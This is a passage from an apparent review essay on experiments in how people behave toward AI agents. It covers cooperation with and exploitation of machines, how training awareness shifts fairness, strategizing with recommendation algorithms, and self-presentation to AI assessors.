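In a Spanish experiment, people exploited a machine even though it played on behalf of a person. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma with other people or with an artificial agent that acted like a human (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting the machine*). In one-shot games, they were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. In repeated games, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent, and more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

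This need not conflict with the American results, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Von Schenk and colleagues compared machines that had a beneficiary with machines that had none, while Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared an agent that had a beneficiary with a person. A beneficiary can make people much more generous to a machine, but still less generous than they would be to someone they deal with directly. In the American experiment, too, people chose the less selfish option about 6 percentage points less often when a machine stood between them and the beneficiary. Dvorak and colleagues likewise found a modest drop when ChatGPT decided for a real person who kept the money.

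Repetition probably explains much of the remaining difference. The American participants learned nothing about their partner from one choice to the next. In a repeated game, players can defect, see what happens and try again. The lack of a human beneficiary can't be the cause, because the Spanish agent played on behalf of a person in both kinds of game and the gap appeared only in the repeated one.

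Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that when a partner always cooperated, participants who thought it was a bot became less cooperative over ten rounds than those who thought it was a person. People may need a few rounds to learn that they can get away with exploiting a machine. The type of game could also matter. A person dividing money decides exactly what the recipient gets, but in a prisoner's dilemma the result also depends on the other player, which may make the harm of defecting less obvious.

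### Expectations and labels

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) asked 402 people to predict their partner's choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so that they could tell exploitation from distrust. Participants cooperated in 50.7% of decisions with partners labeled "human" and 47.8% with partners labeled "AI", a difference that could be due to chance.

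Participants' reasons for defecting differed more than their choices did. The published percentages imply that they defected while expecting cooperation in about 15% of decisions with humans and 21% with AI. They defected while expecting defection in about 35% of decisions with humans and 31% with AI. Exploitation was more common with AI and distrust was less common. These differences nearly canceled out, so a researcher who recorded only the choices would have seen almost the same behavior toward both.

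These figures depend on participants reporting their expectations honestly. If people adjust their beliefs to excuse selfish choices, some who exploited a human may have claimed that they expected the human to defect. Those who exploited a machine would have less need for an excuse. Part of the difference could then be in what people admit rather than what they do, although this would also suggest that exploiting a machine troubles them less.

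The experiment mainly tested gender labels, which affected cooperation more than the label "AI" did. Participants cooperated with 58.6% of partners labeled female and 39.7% of those labeled male, and they favored the female label among both humans and AI. When participants defected, they usually expected a partner labeled male to defect too, but almost half the time they expected a partner labeled female to cooperate. Such exploitation was most common against AI labeled female. Men cooperated less with AI than with humans (42.7% against 47.9%, a borderline result), while women treated the two about the same. People evidently apply some of their social habits to machines, even though they are more willing to exploit machines than humans.

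Expectations can also lower cooperation when every player is human. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, had people play in groups where the other members could sometimes consult AI before deciding. Knowing this made participants contribute less to a common pot and put in less effort in a game where the group's lowest effort limits what everyone earns. They expected less of group members who might use AI and felt more distant from them. Because people received all the money, the lack of a human beneficiary can't explain the drop in cooperation.

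People's behavior also depends on the machine's goal. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with algorithms that either imitated people or maximized profit. Economic theory gives a threshold above which cooperation can be worthwhile in this game, and the threshold predicted people's choices better when they faced the profit-maximizing algorithm. People seem to calculate more when their opponent is maximizing profit.

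But expectations can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty also appears in dictator games, where the partner has no move to make.

### Guilt, empathy and anger

Karpus and colleagues asked participants about guilt only after they had chosen, so Americans' weaker guilt about exploiting an AI may have resulted from the choice rather than caused it. Harrell and Traeger avoided this problem in their second experiment by asking about empathy before the first move. Participants who had just learned that their partner was a bot felt less compassion for it and tried less to see things from its side. They had not yet chosen, so they can't have been excusing a selfish choice. But this result doesn't prove that low empathy caused the lower cooperation, since another attitude toward bots could explain both.

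People don't treat machines as mere objects, however. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports on experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair humans. The evidence was mixed on whether punishing a machine brings the same sense of closure, but participants felt more strongly that justice was done if the machine sounded hurt or promised fairer offers. Participants in Osaka also refused unfair opening offers from the AI about as often as those from people, although they reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with it.

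Von Schenk and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that people punished unkind machines. But their participants didn't punish unkind people either, so their game was a weak test of revenge. If people can be as ready to punish a machine as a person but less willing to share with it, the machine penalty can't come from indifference to everything a machine does.

### Rewards and punishments

People might exploit machines because they expect no consequences. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some groups that each player's three partners were machines. The difference between the groups therefore began with what people believed, not with how real machines play.

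| What players could see or do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also pay to reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also pay to punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also pay to do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

The power to punish and the power to reward each raised contributions in both kinds of group, but neither closed the gap. This suggests that people didn't give machines less only because machines can't punish them. The gap disappeared only when players could both punish and reward. Compared with having just one of these powers, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among people who thought they were playing with machines. Among those who knew they were playing with humans, contributions fell by 1 token, which could be due to chance. So the gap may have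 closed partly because people gave less to other humans.

Makovi and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how players responded to rewards. When only rewards were available, people who believed their partners were machines tended to give less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. Those who knew their partners were humans kept their contributions steady. The pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible. The researchers noticed it only after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. But it fits the evidence from repeated prisoner's dilemmas that people exploit cooperative machines more as a game goes on.

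In groups without rewards or punishments, participants who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as people in all-human groups. This comparison was exploratory, but the result is what one would expect if people mainly care whether someone else benefits. It also agrees with Mutzner and colleagues' finding that labeling one of four players an AI made no clear difference.

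### Whether the treatment carries over to people

If people gave machines less only because a machine has no use for money, playing with one should not affect how they treat the next person. Harrell and Traeger tested this in two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a program described as either a bot or a human, then ten more with a real person.

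Participants who had started with a bot cooperated less with the new partner. In the first experiment, their odds of cooperating were about half those of participants who had started with a supposed human. They were also more likely to doubt that the new partner was real, which could explain some of the difference. The second experiment paired participants at random instead of within the same condition, and the groups no longer differed in how much they doubted their partners. The odds of cooperating were still 26% lower for those who had started with a bot. If the supposed-human group cooperated half the time, the bot group would cooperate about 43% of the time. Adjusting for the earlier empathy ratings reduced the difference in odds to 18%, so lower empathy may explain part of it.

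The first partner's behavior also affected how people treated the next one. People cooperated more with the new partner after playing with a program that copied their last move than after one that chose at random, and they gradually cooperated less after one that always defected. These effects were similar whether people thought the program was a bot or a human. In the second experiment, the benefit of a cooperative first partner faded within about five rounds, while the harm from one that always defected lasted.

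Everyone in these experiments had a first partner, so the results can't show whether playing with a bot made people less cooperative or playing with a supposed human made them more cooperative. They also don't show whether the effect would outlast the experiment. But they suggest that people don't keep their treatment of machines entirely separate from their treatment of one another.

### Which causes the evidence supports

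The best-supported explanation is that no person benefits from what the machine receives, at least when people are just dividing money. In the American experiment, people chose the less selfish option about 21 percentage points less often with a machine whose winnings went to nobody than with a human partner. When a person received the machine's winnings, the drop was only about 6 points. The missing beneficiary therefore accounts for roughly 70% of the larger drop, though this share would probably be different in a repeated game.

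Lower empathy plausibly causes some of the rest, since it appears before people make any choice and would also help explain the carryover to other people. Expectations matter when the partner also makes a choice, but they can lead people to treat a machine better as well as worse. A lack of punishment alone does not explain why people give machines less, though the threat of punishment may stop people from testing how far they can exploit a machine.

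Many people who knew nothing about the machine's winnings gave little and then reported that nobody had lost anything. This complicates the main explanation, because for some people the belief that a machine's losses harm no one may be an excuse for taking the money rather than their reason for taking it.

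## What people do when their choices train an algorithm

In the games described so far, the experimenters did not tell participants that a machine would learn from their choices. Many users of AI products know that this happens, or could find out from the terms they agree to. Two research teams have run money games in which they told participants that their choices would train an algorithm. In one team's games, people gave up money when they knew they were training an AI. In the other team's games, people chose more selfishly when the algorithm also learned from other people's choices than when it learned only from their own.

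### Turning down money to train a fairer AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play the responder in an ultimatum game. In each of 24 rounds, a person or an AI offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that an AI would learn from their answers and that they would face this AI in a later session. As a reminder, these participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

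The two groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often, but the group training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3. They may have done this to earn more later, since an AI that learns that people reject low offers may make higher ones, and the researchers had promised to triple the bonus rate in the later session. In a second experiment with 335 people, the researchers therefore told one training group that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face it themselves, and both rejected more of them than the control group.

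Treiman and colleagues graph the acceptance rates for each offer without listing the numbers, but we can estimate the size of the shifts from their statistical tests. The table gives the increase in rejections over the control group, in standard deviations.

| Who will face the AI | Offers of $1 to $3 | Offers of $4 to $6 |
|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 0.36 | −0.08 (not significant) |
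| The participant (second experiment) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Other people (second experiment) | 0.69 | 0.29 |

In the second experiment, the extra rejections of fair offers seem to have come from offers of $4, since the groups did not differ at $5 and $6. Participants who were training the AI apparently held out for a more even split. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference, so the shift came from the training rather than the partner.

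Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round came up, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and that the shift might disappear if fairness cost more. But pressing a thumbs-down button is also free, so the low stakes matter less for that kind of feedback than for decisions about real money.

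### Profit, fairness or habit

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same shift across five experiments. One experiment removed the webcam icon, which might have made people act more fairly by making them feel watched. Participants still gave up money, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the research, describes another version in which no participant would ever face the trained AI, and the results were much the same.

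A wish to protect people from an unfair machine can't easily explain this last result, because no one was going to deal with the machine. The result also counts against the reciprocity explanation that Treiman and colleagues raised in 2023, in which people train a fair AI for others in the hope that others will do the same for them.

A simpler possibility is that talk of training makes people think about fairness, and they then act on it without considering what the AI will do. Kool suggests something similar in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, saying that people may have been "taking the easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

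The shift also outlasted the training. Participants returned two or three days after a first session of about five minutes, and the researchers told them their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit. Five minutes is a short time to form a habit, and participants may instead have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or decided that the stricter standard was right.

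Whatever the cause, a developer could not recover these people's ordinary behavior just by announcing that training had stopped and then collecting new data. The change in their behavior also lasted longer than the benefit of a cooperative first partner did in Harrell and Traeger's experiments.

In the early experiments, fairness and profit mostly favored the same choices, because a responder gains from an AI that makes generous offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated the two by having participants train an AI responder instead of an AI proposer. In a later session, this AI would answer proposals from the participants themselves or from other people. The profitable strategy was to accept every offer, which earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from participants who later made proposals to it. Across three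 experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers.

Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people train AI by intuition, following social norms, rather than deliberating about how to earn the most. The result is good evidence that people weren't motivated by profit, but weaker evidence about how they think, because someone could reason carefully and still decide that an AI should refuse unfair offers. To tell intuition from deliberation, researchers would need another measure, such as how long people take to choose or what they choose under time pressure.

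### Dictators who train an algorithm

Responders in an ultimatum game receive the unfair offers. The second team gave participants the opposite role, in which being fair costs them money and nobody can retaliate.

In the basic design, participants first earn points by completing five tedious tasks. The experimenters then pair them up and make one member of each pair the dictator, who chooses 30 times between two ways of dividing points. The selfish option always gives the dictator at least as many points as the other option. The games vary in who is ahead, which option has the larger total, and whether the two players' interests conflict.

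In round 31, a random forest makes the choice. This standard algorithm combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. It learns from the dictator's 30 choices and predicts which of two new options the dictator would pick, and the pair receives the payoffs from that option. Dictators know all of this before they start. The pair is also paid for one of the first 30 rounds, chosen at random, and the algorithm's decision determines about half of their earnings.

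Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used this design to test whether dictators would consider people who came after them. They told some dictators that the same 30 choices would also train an algorithm to decide for a pair in a future session. Knowing this did not change the dictators' choices, and neither did giving the current pair a share of the future pair's earnings.

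Dictators did change their choices when they could end up in the receiver's place. In one version, there was a 50% chance that the dictator and the receiver would swap their payoffs from the algorithm's decision. In another, they had the same chance of swapping the money they would get from the future pair's earnings. In the second version, dictators more often chose the option that reduced inequality, and more often chose the larger total payoff even when it cost them money.

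Self-interest explains part of this. A dictator with an even chance of getting either player's payoff can expect half the pair's total, so even a selfish dictator would want the algorithm to choose the larger total. Klockmann and colleagues report that the change was too large for this calculation to explain. Dislike of risk might account for some of the rest, since an equal split gives the dictator the same payoff either way.

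The experimenters borrowed the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed that people should choose a society's rules without knowing what position they will have in it. An algorithm trained this way would learn what division people accept when they don't know their own position, which may be quite different from how they treat others when they know it.

### When other people's data count too

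Most real algorithms learn from many people at once, which lowers each person's pivotality, or how much their choices determine what the trained algorithm later does. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) compared four groups of dictators, 127 in all, who played the same 30 games but contributed different shares of the training data.

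| Dictator's share of the data | Who the algorithm decides for | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests | Weight on receiver's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Own pair | 70.3% | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| 100% | Another pair | 70.9% | 68.5% | 0.38 |
| 50%, with one other dictator | Both dictators' pairs | 77.3% | 80.1% | 0.25 |
| 1%, with 99 other dictators | Own pair | 79.2% | 80.3% | 0.25 |

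The fourth column covers only games in which one option was better for the dictator and the other was better for the receiver. The weights in the last column have the same meaning as in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. A dictator who is ahead and has a weight of 0.39 would give up about 65 cents to raise the receiver's payoff by €1, while one with a weight of 0.25 would give up about 33 cents.

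Klockmann and colleagues estimated these weights using a formula with the same form as Bradley–Terry, so in effect they fitted a simple reward model to each group. The experimenters had assigned people to groups at random, yet the models imply that some groups care considerably more about others than other groups do.

A change in the stakes can't easily explain the difference. When a dictator is the only source of data, each choice affects payoffs twice, once in the current round and once through the algorithm. This doubles both the cost of generosity to the dictator and the benefit to the receiver, which leaves the trade-off between them unchanged. When the dictator supplies 1% of the data, the effect through the algorithm nearly vanishes for both. Someone who puts a fixed weight on the receiver's payoff faces the same trade-off in either case, and so should make the same choice.

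Dictators in the pooled group might have taken more in the current rounds to make up for losing control over their later earnings. The group whose choices trained an algorithm for another pair tests this explanation, because these dictators also had no control over their own later earnings but were fully responsible for someone else's. They chose about as selfishly as dictators who trained an algorithm for their own pair. Klockmann and colleagues concluded that responsibility affected the dictators' choices and incentives did not.

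Each group had only about 30 dictators, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence by itself. The published averages and standard errors are compatible with the group training for others being from 10 points less to 15 points more selfish when interests conflicted. A more direct comparison is between this group and the one whose data the experimenters pooled with 99 others', because neither had any real influence on its own later earnings. The pooled group was about 12 points more selfish, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. This supports the explanation based on responsibility, though the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

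Sharing responsibility with one person had as much effect as sharing it with 99. Dictators seem to have responded to whether they were the sole trainer, not to the exact size of their share. The comparison isn't perfect, because dictators who supplied half the data also affected a second pair, but in the earlier experiment affecting a second pair made no difference by itself.

Pooling reduced the dictators' influence only on round 31, which the algorithm decided. The extra selfishness appeared in the first 30 rounds, when they still decided alone what the receiver would get, and one of those rounds counted for real money. If pooling gave them an excuse, it didn't apply to the choices in which they were less generous.

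Pooling did not change dictators' choices by making them expect more selfishness from other people. Before learning the algorithm's decision, the three groups that depended on other dictators' data guessed what an algorithm trained on those data would choose, and their average guesses did not differ significantly. But for each additional selfish choice, out of three, that individual dictators expected from the algorithm, the share of their own choices that were selfish was about 9 percentage points higher.

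This link was strongest among dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair and was not significant in the pooled group. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people whose data hardly affect the algorithm don't need other people's selfishness as a justification. But the two groups' estimates are too imprecise to show that the link differs between them. Dictators also gave their guesses after choosing.

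*Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that the difference also appeared in the algorithms, and those trained under diluted responsibility favored selfish decisions. The evidence for the direction of the effect is fair, but its size is very uncertain. When interests conflicted, the 14-point gap between the pooled group and dictators who trained an algorithm alone for their own pair has a confidence interval of about 3 to 26 points. The statistical evidence also weakens somewhat after adjusting for age, gender and field of study.

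A larger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group whose choices didn't train an algorithm, so it can't show whether pooling made people more selfish than usual or sole responsibility made them more generous than usual. Dictators who trained an algorithm alone for their own pair put some positive weight on the receiver's payoff even when the receiver was ahead, which Klockmann and colleagues describe as unusual. This hints that sole responsibility made people more generous, in which case the pooled data might be closer to their ordinary behavior.

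### Why knowing about training can push behavior either way

The two teams' results look less contradictory once it's clear what each compared.

| Study | Who the trained AI affects | One person's share of the data | Compared with | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues, 2023 | The participant, or others | Not stated | No training | Fairer |
| TRIADS account of a later version | Nobody | Not stated | No training | Fairer |
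| Klockmann and colleagues, future pairs | Own pair and a future pair | 100% | Training for own pair only | None |
| Klockmann and colleagues, payoffs may swap | Own pair and a future pair | 100% | Fixed roles | Fairer |
| Klockmann and colleagues, another pair | Another pair | 100% | Training for own pair only | None |
| Klockmann and colleagues, shared or pooled data | Own pair, or own and another | 50% or 1% | Being the only source of data | More selfish |

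Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew their choices would train an AI with people who did not. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about the training and varied either its consequences or each person's share of the training data. A person could therefore, without inconsistency, become fairer on learning that their choices train an AI, and then less fair on learning that many other people's choices train it too.

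Both teams also found that people's choices depended little on who would deal with the trained algorithm. Responders were about as strict when training it for other people as for themselves, and dictators chose similarly for their own pair and for another. Telling dictators about future recipients affected their choices only when the dictators themselves might lose out. These experiments give developers little reason to expect that reminding people about other users will produce more considerate data.

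Participants' roles might explain some of the difference between the two sets of games. Responders who insist on fairness protect people in their own position, while dictators have to give up an advantage to be fair. Dictators became fairer when they might end up as the receiver. On this view, people teach an algorithm to favor whichever side they expect to be on. But in the 2025 experiments, some participants who expected to make proposals to the AI they were training still rejected unfair offers, even though they would have earned more by teaching it to accept them.

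A sense of responsibility fits more of the evidence. People have a reason to set a good example if they think of an algorithm's behavior as their own doing, but sharing the job with others gives them an excuse not to. However, in their 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would use their answers. Participants could have imagined an AI that copies their answers, one that tries to make fair offers, or one that looks for the lowest offer they will accept. The researchers expected people to become stricter if they knew an AI was trying to maximize its own earnings, but did not test this.

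People who believe they are training an algorithm do not always behave well. In 2016, Twitter users discovered that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations and deliberately taught it to post racist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its launch. Participants in the laboratory may have taught fairness because the ultimatum game is mainly about fairness.

Whether the shift makes the data worse depends on what a developer wants to learn. Treiman gives the example of drivers who know they are training a self-driving car and so drive more carefully than usual. In a city where people often speed through yellow lights, a car that always stops at yellow lights could be dangerous, because other drivers won't expect it. The careful data would be misleading for predicting traffic, but they might be better than ordinary driving data for deciding how a car should treat pedestrians,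 because they reflect what people want a machine to do when they think about it.

The same goes for the ultimatum game. If someone rejects $3 only while training an AI, the rejection may honestly reflect how they think an AI should divide money, but not what they would otherwise accept. A reward model fitted to the rejections alone can't separate the two. The dictators' behavior is harder to defend as a considered judgment, since few people would say that a machine should be more selfish because it has learned from 100 people instead of one.

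### One conversation among millions

The condition in which a dictator supplied 1% of the data is the closest of these to ordinary chatbot use, though one conversation in a dataset of a million is a share 10,000 times smaller. A share of 50% had about the same effect as one of 1%, so there is no particular reason to expect people to become still more selfish as their share shrinks further.

But dictators knew exactly how large their share was, and few chatbot users think about theirs. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) came closer to how people actually consent to the use of their data. In its first experiment, some participants in an ultimatum game could choose whether to let an AI learn from their answers, and some could read about how it would use those answers for future participants. Most agreed to the training, and most did not read the information.

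Participants who agreed without reading the information behaved much like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, a detailed notice affected reading time and how people played no more than a brief one did.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling users about training affects the data only if the users engage with what they are told. This is plausible, but reading was voluntary. People who choose to read a notice may already be more concerned about fairness, and might have rejected more offers even without it. Requiring a random half of the participants to read the notice would separate the two explanations.

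A dataset collected with consent would mix people who behave normally with a minority who insist on fairer treatment, and it would usually contain no record of who had read the consent notice. A rule that led more people to read the notice would also change the mix, so data from before and after the rule might differ even if people's values had not changed.

Awareness of training probably affects a typical user less than it affected participants in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, where the researchers explained the training to everyone and usually reminded them of it each round. The effect should be larger for products that visibly adapt to one person, such as a video feed whose user swipes past a clip to see fewer like it, because that user is in a position much closer to that of the dictator-game participant who trains an algorithm alone.

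Even the pooled condition differs from a chatbot conversation. The dictators divided money between themselves and another person, so caring less about the result meant taking more. Someone who rates an answer usually can't gain anything at another person's expense. If diluted responsibility affects ratings, it seems more likely to make people careless than selfish. A user who thinks that one click in a million makes no difference may press whichever button makes the question go away. None of these experiments measured the effort or accuracy of feedback, so this remains a guess.

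People can also withhold their data. Most of these games didn't offer that option, and in the experiment that did, most participants agreed to the training, though they had little to lose. Writers and artists whose work ends up in training data have more at stake, and *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, an economics working paper, argues that strategic behavior can greatly affect datasets made of such work.

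The newer experiments add to the evidence that people change their behavior when they train an AI, but all of it comes from two research teams, each using a single game. Treiman and colleagues included a control group whose answers did not train an AI, but they did not vary how much each participant's answers would count. Klockmann and colleagues told participants exactly how much their answers would count but had no such control group. An experiment that combined the two designs could tell some responders that their answers were the AI's only source of data, others that they were one source among a million, and a third group nothing about training. If the second and third groups behaved alike, developers who pool data from many users would have less reason to worry that awareness of training distorts the data.

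## How people teach and steer systems that learn about them

The games described so far set people's interests against someone else's. In daily life, most people who train a system just want it to work well for them, whether it picks their music or controls a robot. They still change their behavior when they think it is learning about them, sometimes to make their wishes clearer.

### Training a music player

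Recommendation algorithms choose songs, videos or products for each user by learning from how they responded to earlier ones. Their designers usually assume that someone who skips a song would have skipped it no matter which algorithm picked it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) by building a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. They recruited 750 people to use it and analyzed the behavior of 657.

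Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. The player picked every song at random, so any systematic difference between groups came from what the researchers had told them. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would recommend new music to them at the end, and the other half that they were studying what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song (dwell time). They told the rest nothing about how the algorithm worked.

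| What participants believed | Compared with | Change per session |
|---|---|---|
| They will get personal recommendations | The study is about general taste | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds |
| The algorithm mainly tracks likes | No information | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| The algorithm mainly tracks dwell time | No information | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |

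Participants who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song. They seem to have used the session to sort through music rather than to enjoy it. A company that measured enjoyment by listening time would conclude that these participants liked the songs less, even though everyone's songs came from the same pool.

The effect of promising recommendations is good evidence that people act with the algorithm in mind, because each participant saw only one description of the study and couldn't easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The effect of naming a signal is harder to interpret, because telling people that likes count is close to asking for likes. But participants who were told about dwell time gave fewer likes, though nobody had mentioned likes to them.

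If people used the named signal only to improve their own recommendations, naming it should have had a larger effect on participants who expected to receive recommendations. The experiment showed no clear sign of a larger effect. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits from other music services. Another possibility is that participants with nothing to gain were trying to help, and used the signal they thought the algorithm could read.

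The experiment also bears on whether people put less effort into feedback that developers pool with other people's. Participants who thought they were contributing to a picture of general taste gave fewer ratings than those who thought they were training an algorithm for themselves. Pooling may have made the first group less diligent, but that group also had no recommendations to look forward to, and fewer ratings aren't necessarily less accurate.

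The promise of recommendations affected people differently, so two users with the same aim can leave quite different records. Participants under 35 made 5.6 more fast skips in response, while older participants made only 1.3 more and seemed to make more use of the other buttons instead. People who used music services several times a week also increased their ratings more than those who rarely used them.

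### Speaking to an algorithm and hiding from it

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified 47% of the answers as definite strategizing, 28% as none and 25% as unclear. These figures are rough because the shares varied widely across ten runs of the classification, and the question gave examples of strategizing, which may have encouraged people to report it.

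Some respondents said they use a browser's incognito mode to look something up without affecting their recommendations, or to avoid ads for something embarrassing. One has many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't influence the main one. Another gives likes to videos they dislike and dislikes to videos they enjoy, to be "purposefully unpredictable". During the experiment, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they love the band and wanted to hear more punk.

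All of these people are steering an algorithm, but only some are hiding a preference from it. The thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song misrepresents what the person thinks of the song but accurately reflects their taste in genre. An algorithm that used it to choose artists would learn something true, and a designer who knew why the person pressed the button could learn even more. But knowing why someone used incognito mode would not reveal what they looked at. The remaining record may be accurate, but it omits whatever people found embarrassing or unlike their usual taste. The unpredictable user also adds false information to the record.

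Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, developed a theory of this behavior before the experiment. They model it as a repeated game in which a platform commits to a method of choosing content and the user, who knows the method, decides how to respond. The platform updates its beliefs about the user after each response. A naive user chooses the best response for the moment, while a strategic user chooses responses that lead to the best results in the long run.

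Suppose a user would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video but expects that clicking on it will fill the next ten slots with cat videos worth only 0.3 each. If the user ignores it, the next ten videos will be a mixture worth 0.5 each. Clicking gives 1 + 3 = 4 units and ignoring gives 0 + 5 = 5, so a strategic user ignores a video they would have enjoyed, and the platform records a lack of interest in cats. If the platform changed its algorithm so that one click had little effect, the same user would start clicking on cat videos even though their taste had not changed.

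According to the theory, users' strategic behavior can help a platform as long as the algorithm stays the same and the user and the platform have similar goals, because the user provides hints that the platform would otherwise miss. But it also means that the data no longer predict how the user would behave under a different algorithm. This matters for chatbots too, since developers often use feedback on one version of a system to build the next.

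The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform works. This is rarely true, but its creators expect users' misconceptions to make the problem worse. They also doubt that platforms can solve the problem by switching to a signal that users don't know about. A platform might replace likes with dwell time, for example, but users can find out and start managing that too. One survey respondent already clicks away quickly from uninteresting posts so that the algorithm won't count lingering as interest. The 2023 paper instead recommends that platforms give users no reason to strategize, for example by letting them choose among several algorithms.

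### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

Job applicants have a stronger reason than music listeners to control what a system concludes about them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants to test whether people describe themselves differently when an AI rather than a person will judge them. They focused on whether people present themselves as analytical or intuitive.

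The table gives the main comparisons as Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples. Goergen and colleagues reported a correlation for the ranking tasks, converted here to an approximate d.

| Task | Participants | More analytical for an AI than for a person (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for a real freelance job | 278 | 0.25 |
| Imagine applying to a college | 513 | 0.44 |
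| Imagine applying for a job (representative US sample) | 1,166 | 0.30 |
| Describe oneself twice, several days apart | 1,138 | 0.26 |
| Rank one's own traits to join a paid research pool | 1,789 | About 0.2 |
| Three further ranking experiments | 7,061 | About 0.1 to 0.3 |

The effect is small to medium but very consistent. The freelance study is the weakest evidence because the researchers could not assign applicants strictly at random. It is still useful because people applying for real work behaved much like people imagining an application.

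In one experiment, people rated how analytical their approach to tasks was on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 among people who faced no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. A human assessor also changes how people present themselves, but in this experiment the AI's effect was more than twice as large.

The shift came from participants' belief that an AI would value analytical traits much more than a person would. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. When asked instead why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did for a human. Telling applicants that an AI would screen them and a person would make the final decision reduced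 the effect but did not remove it.

Unlike the machine penalty, in which people treat an AI worse than they would a person, the problem here is that participants gave the AI the answers they expected it to reward. Those answers depended on a belief that may be false. A system that learned about people from them would overestimate how analytical its users are, which could seem to confirm that analytical people are the ones who use it.

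In an exploratory analysis, people who expected an AI assessor also played down their creativity, willingness to take risks, and consideration of ethical and social matters. This is more worrying for learning values, because if people think a machine doesn't take ethics into account, they may leave their ethical concerns out of what they tell it. However, these participants were trying to win something, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter has less reason to change how they present themselves.

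The change could also affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who scored 6 or more on the analytical scale, 27% of participants would have passed with an AI assessor but failed with a human one. The share who would have passed because of the assessor is likely smaller, since people's answers vary a little from one occasion to the next and some of them would probably have passed anyway.

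### Praise as a message

Robotics researchers encountered a more benign version of this problem about 20 years ago. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Several early systems let a person supply the rewards, on the assumption that people would use them as the algorithm did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this assumption with 18 people, who trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages.

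Participants could attach a message to a particular object, and the instructions said that messages were feedback on what Sophie had done. Yet 15 of the 18 participants sometimes rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with these objects that deserved praise, so the participants were presumably suggesting what to pick up next. The algorithm could not interpret suggestions and treated these messages as rewards for the current situation.

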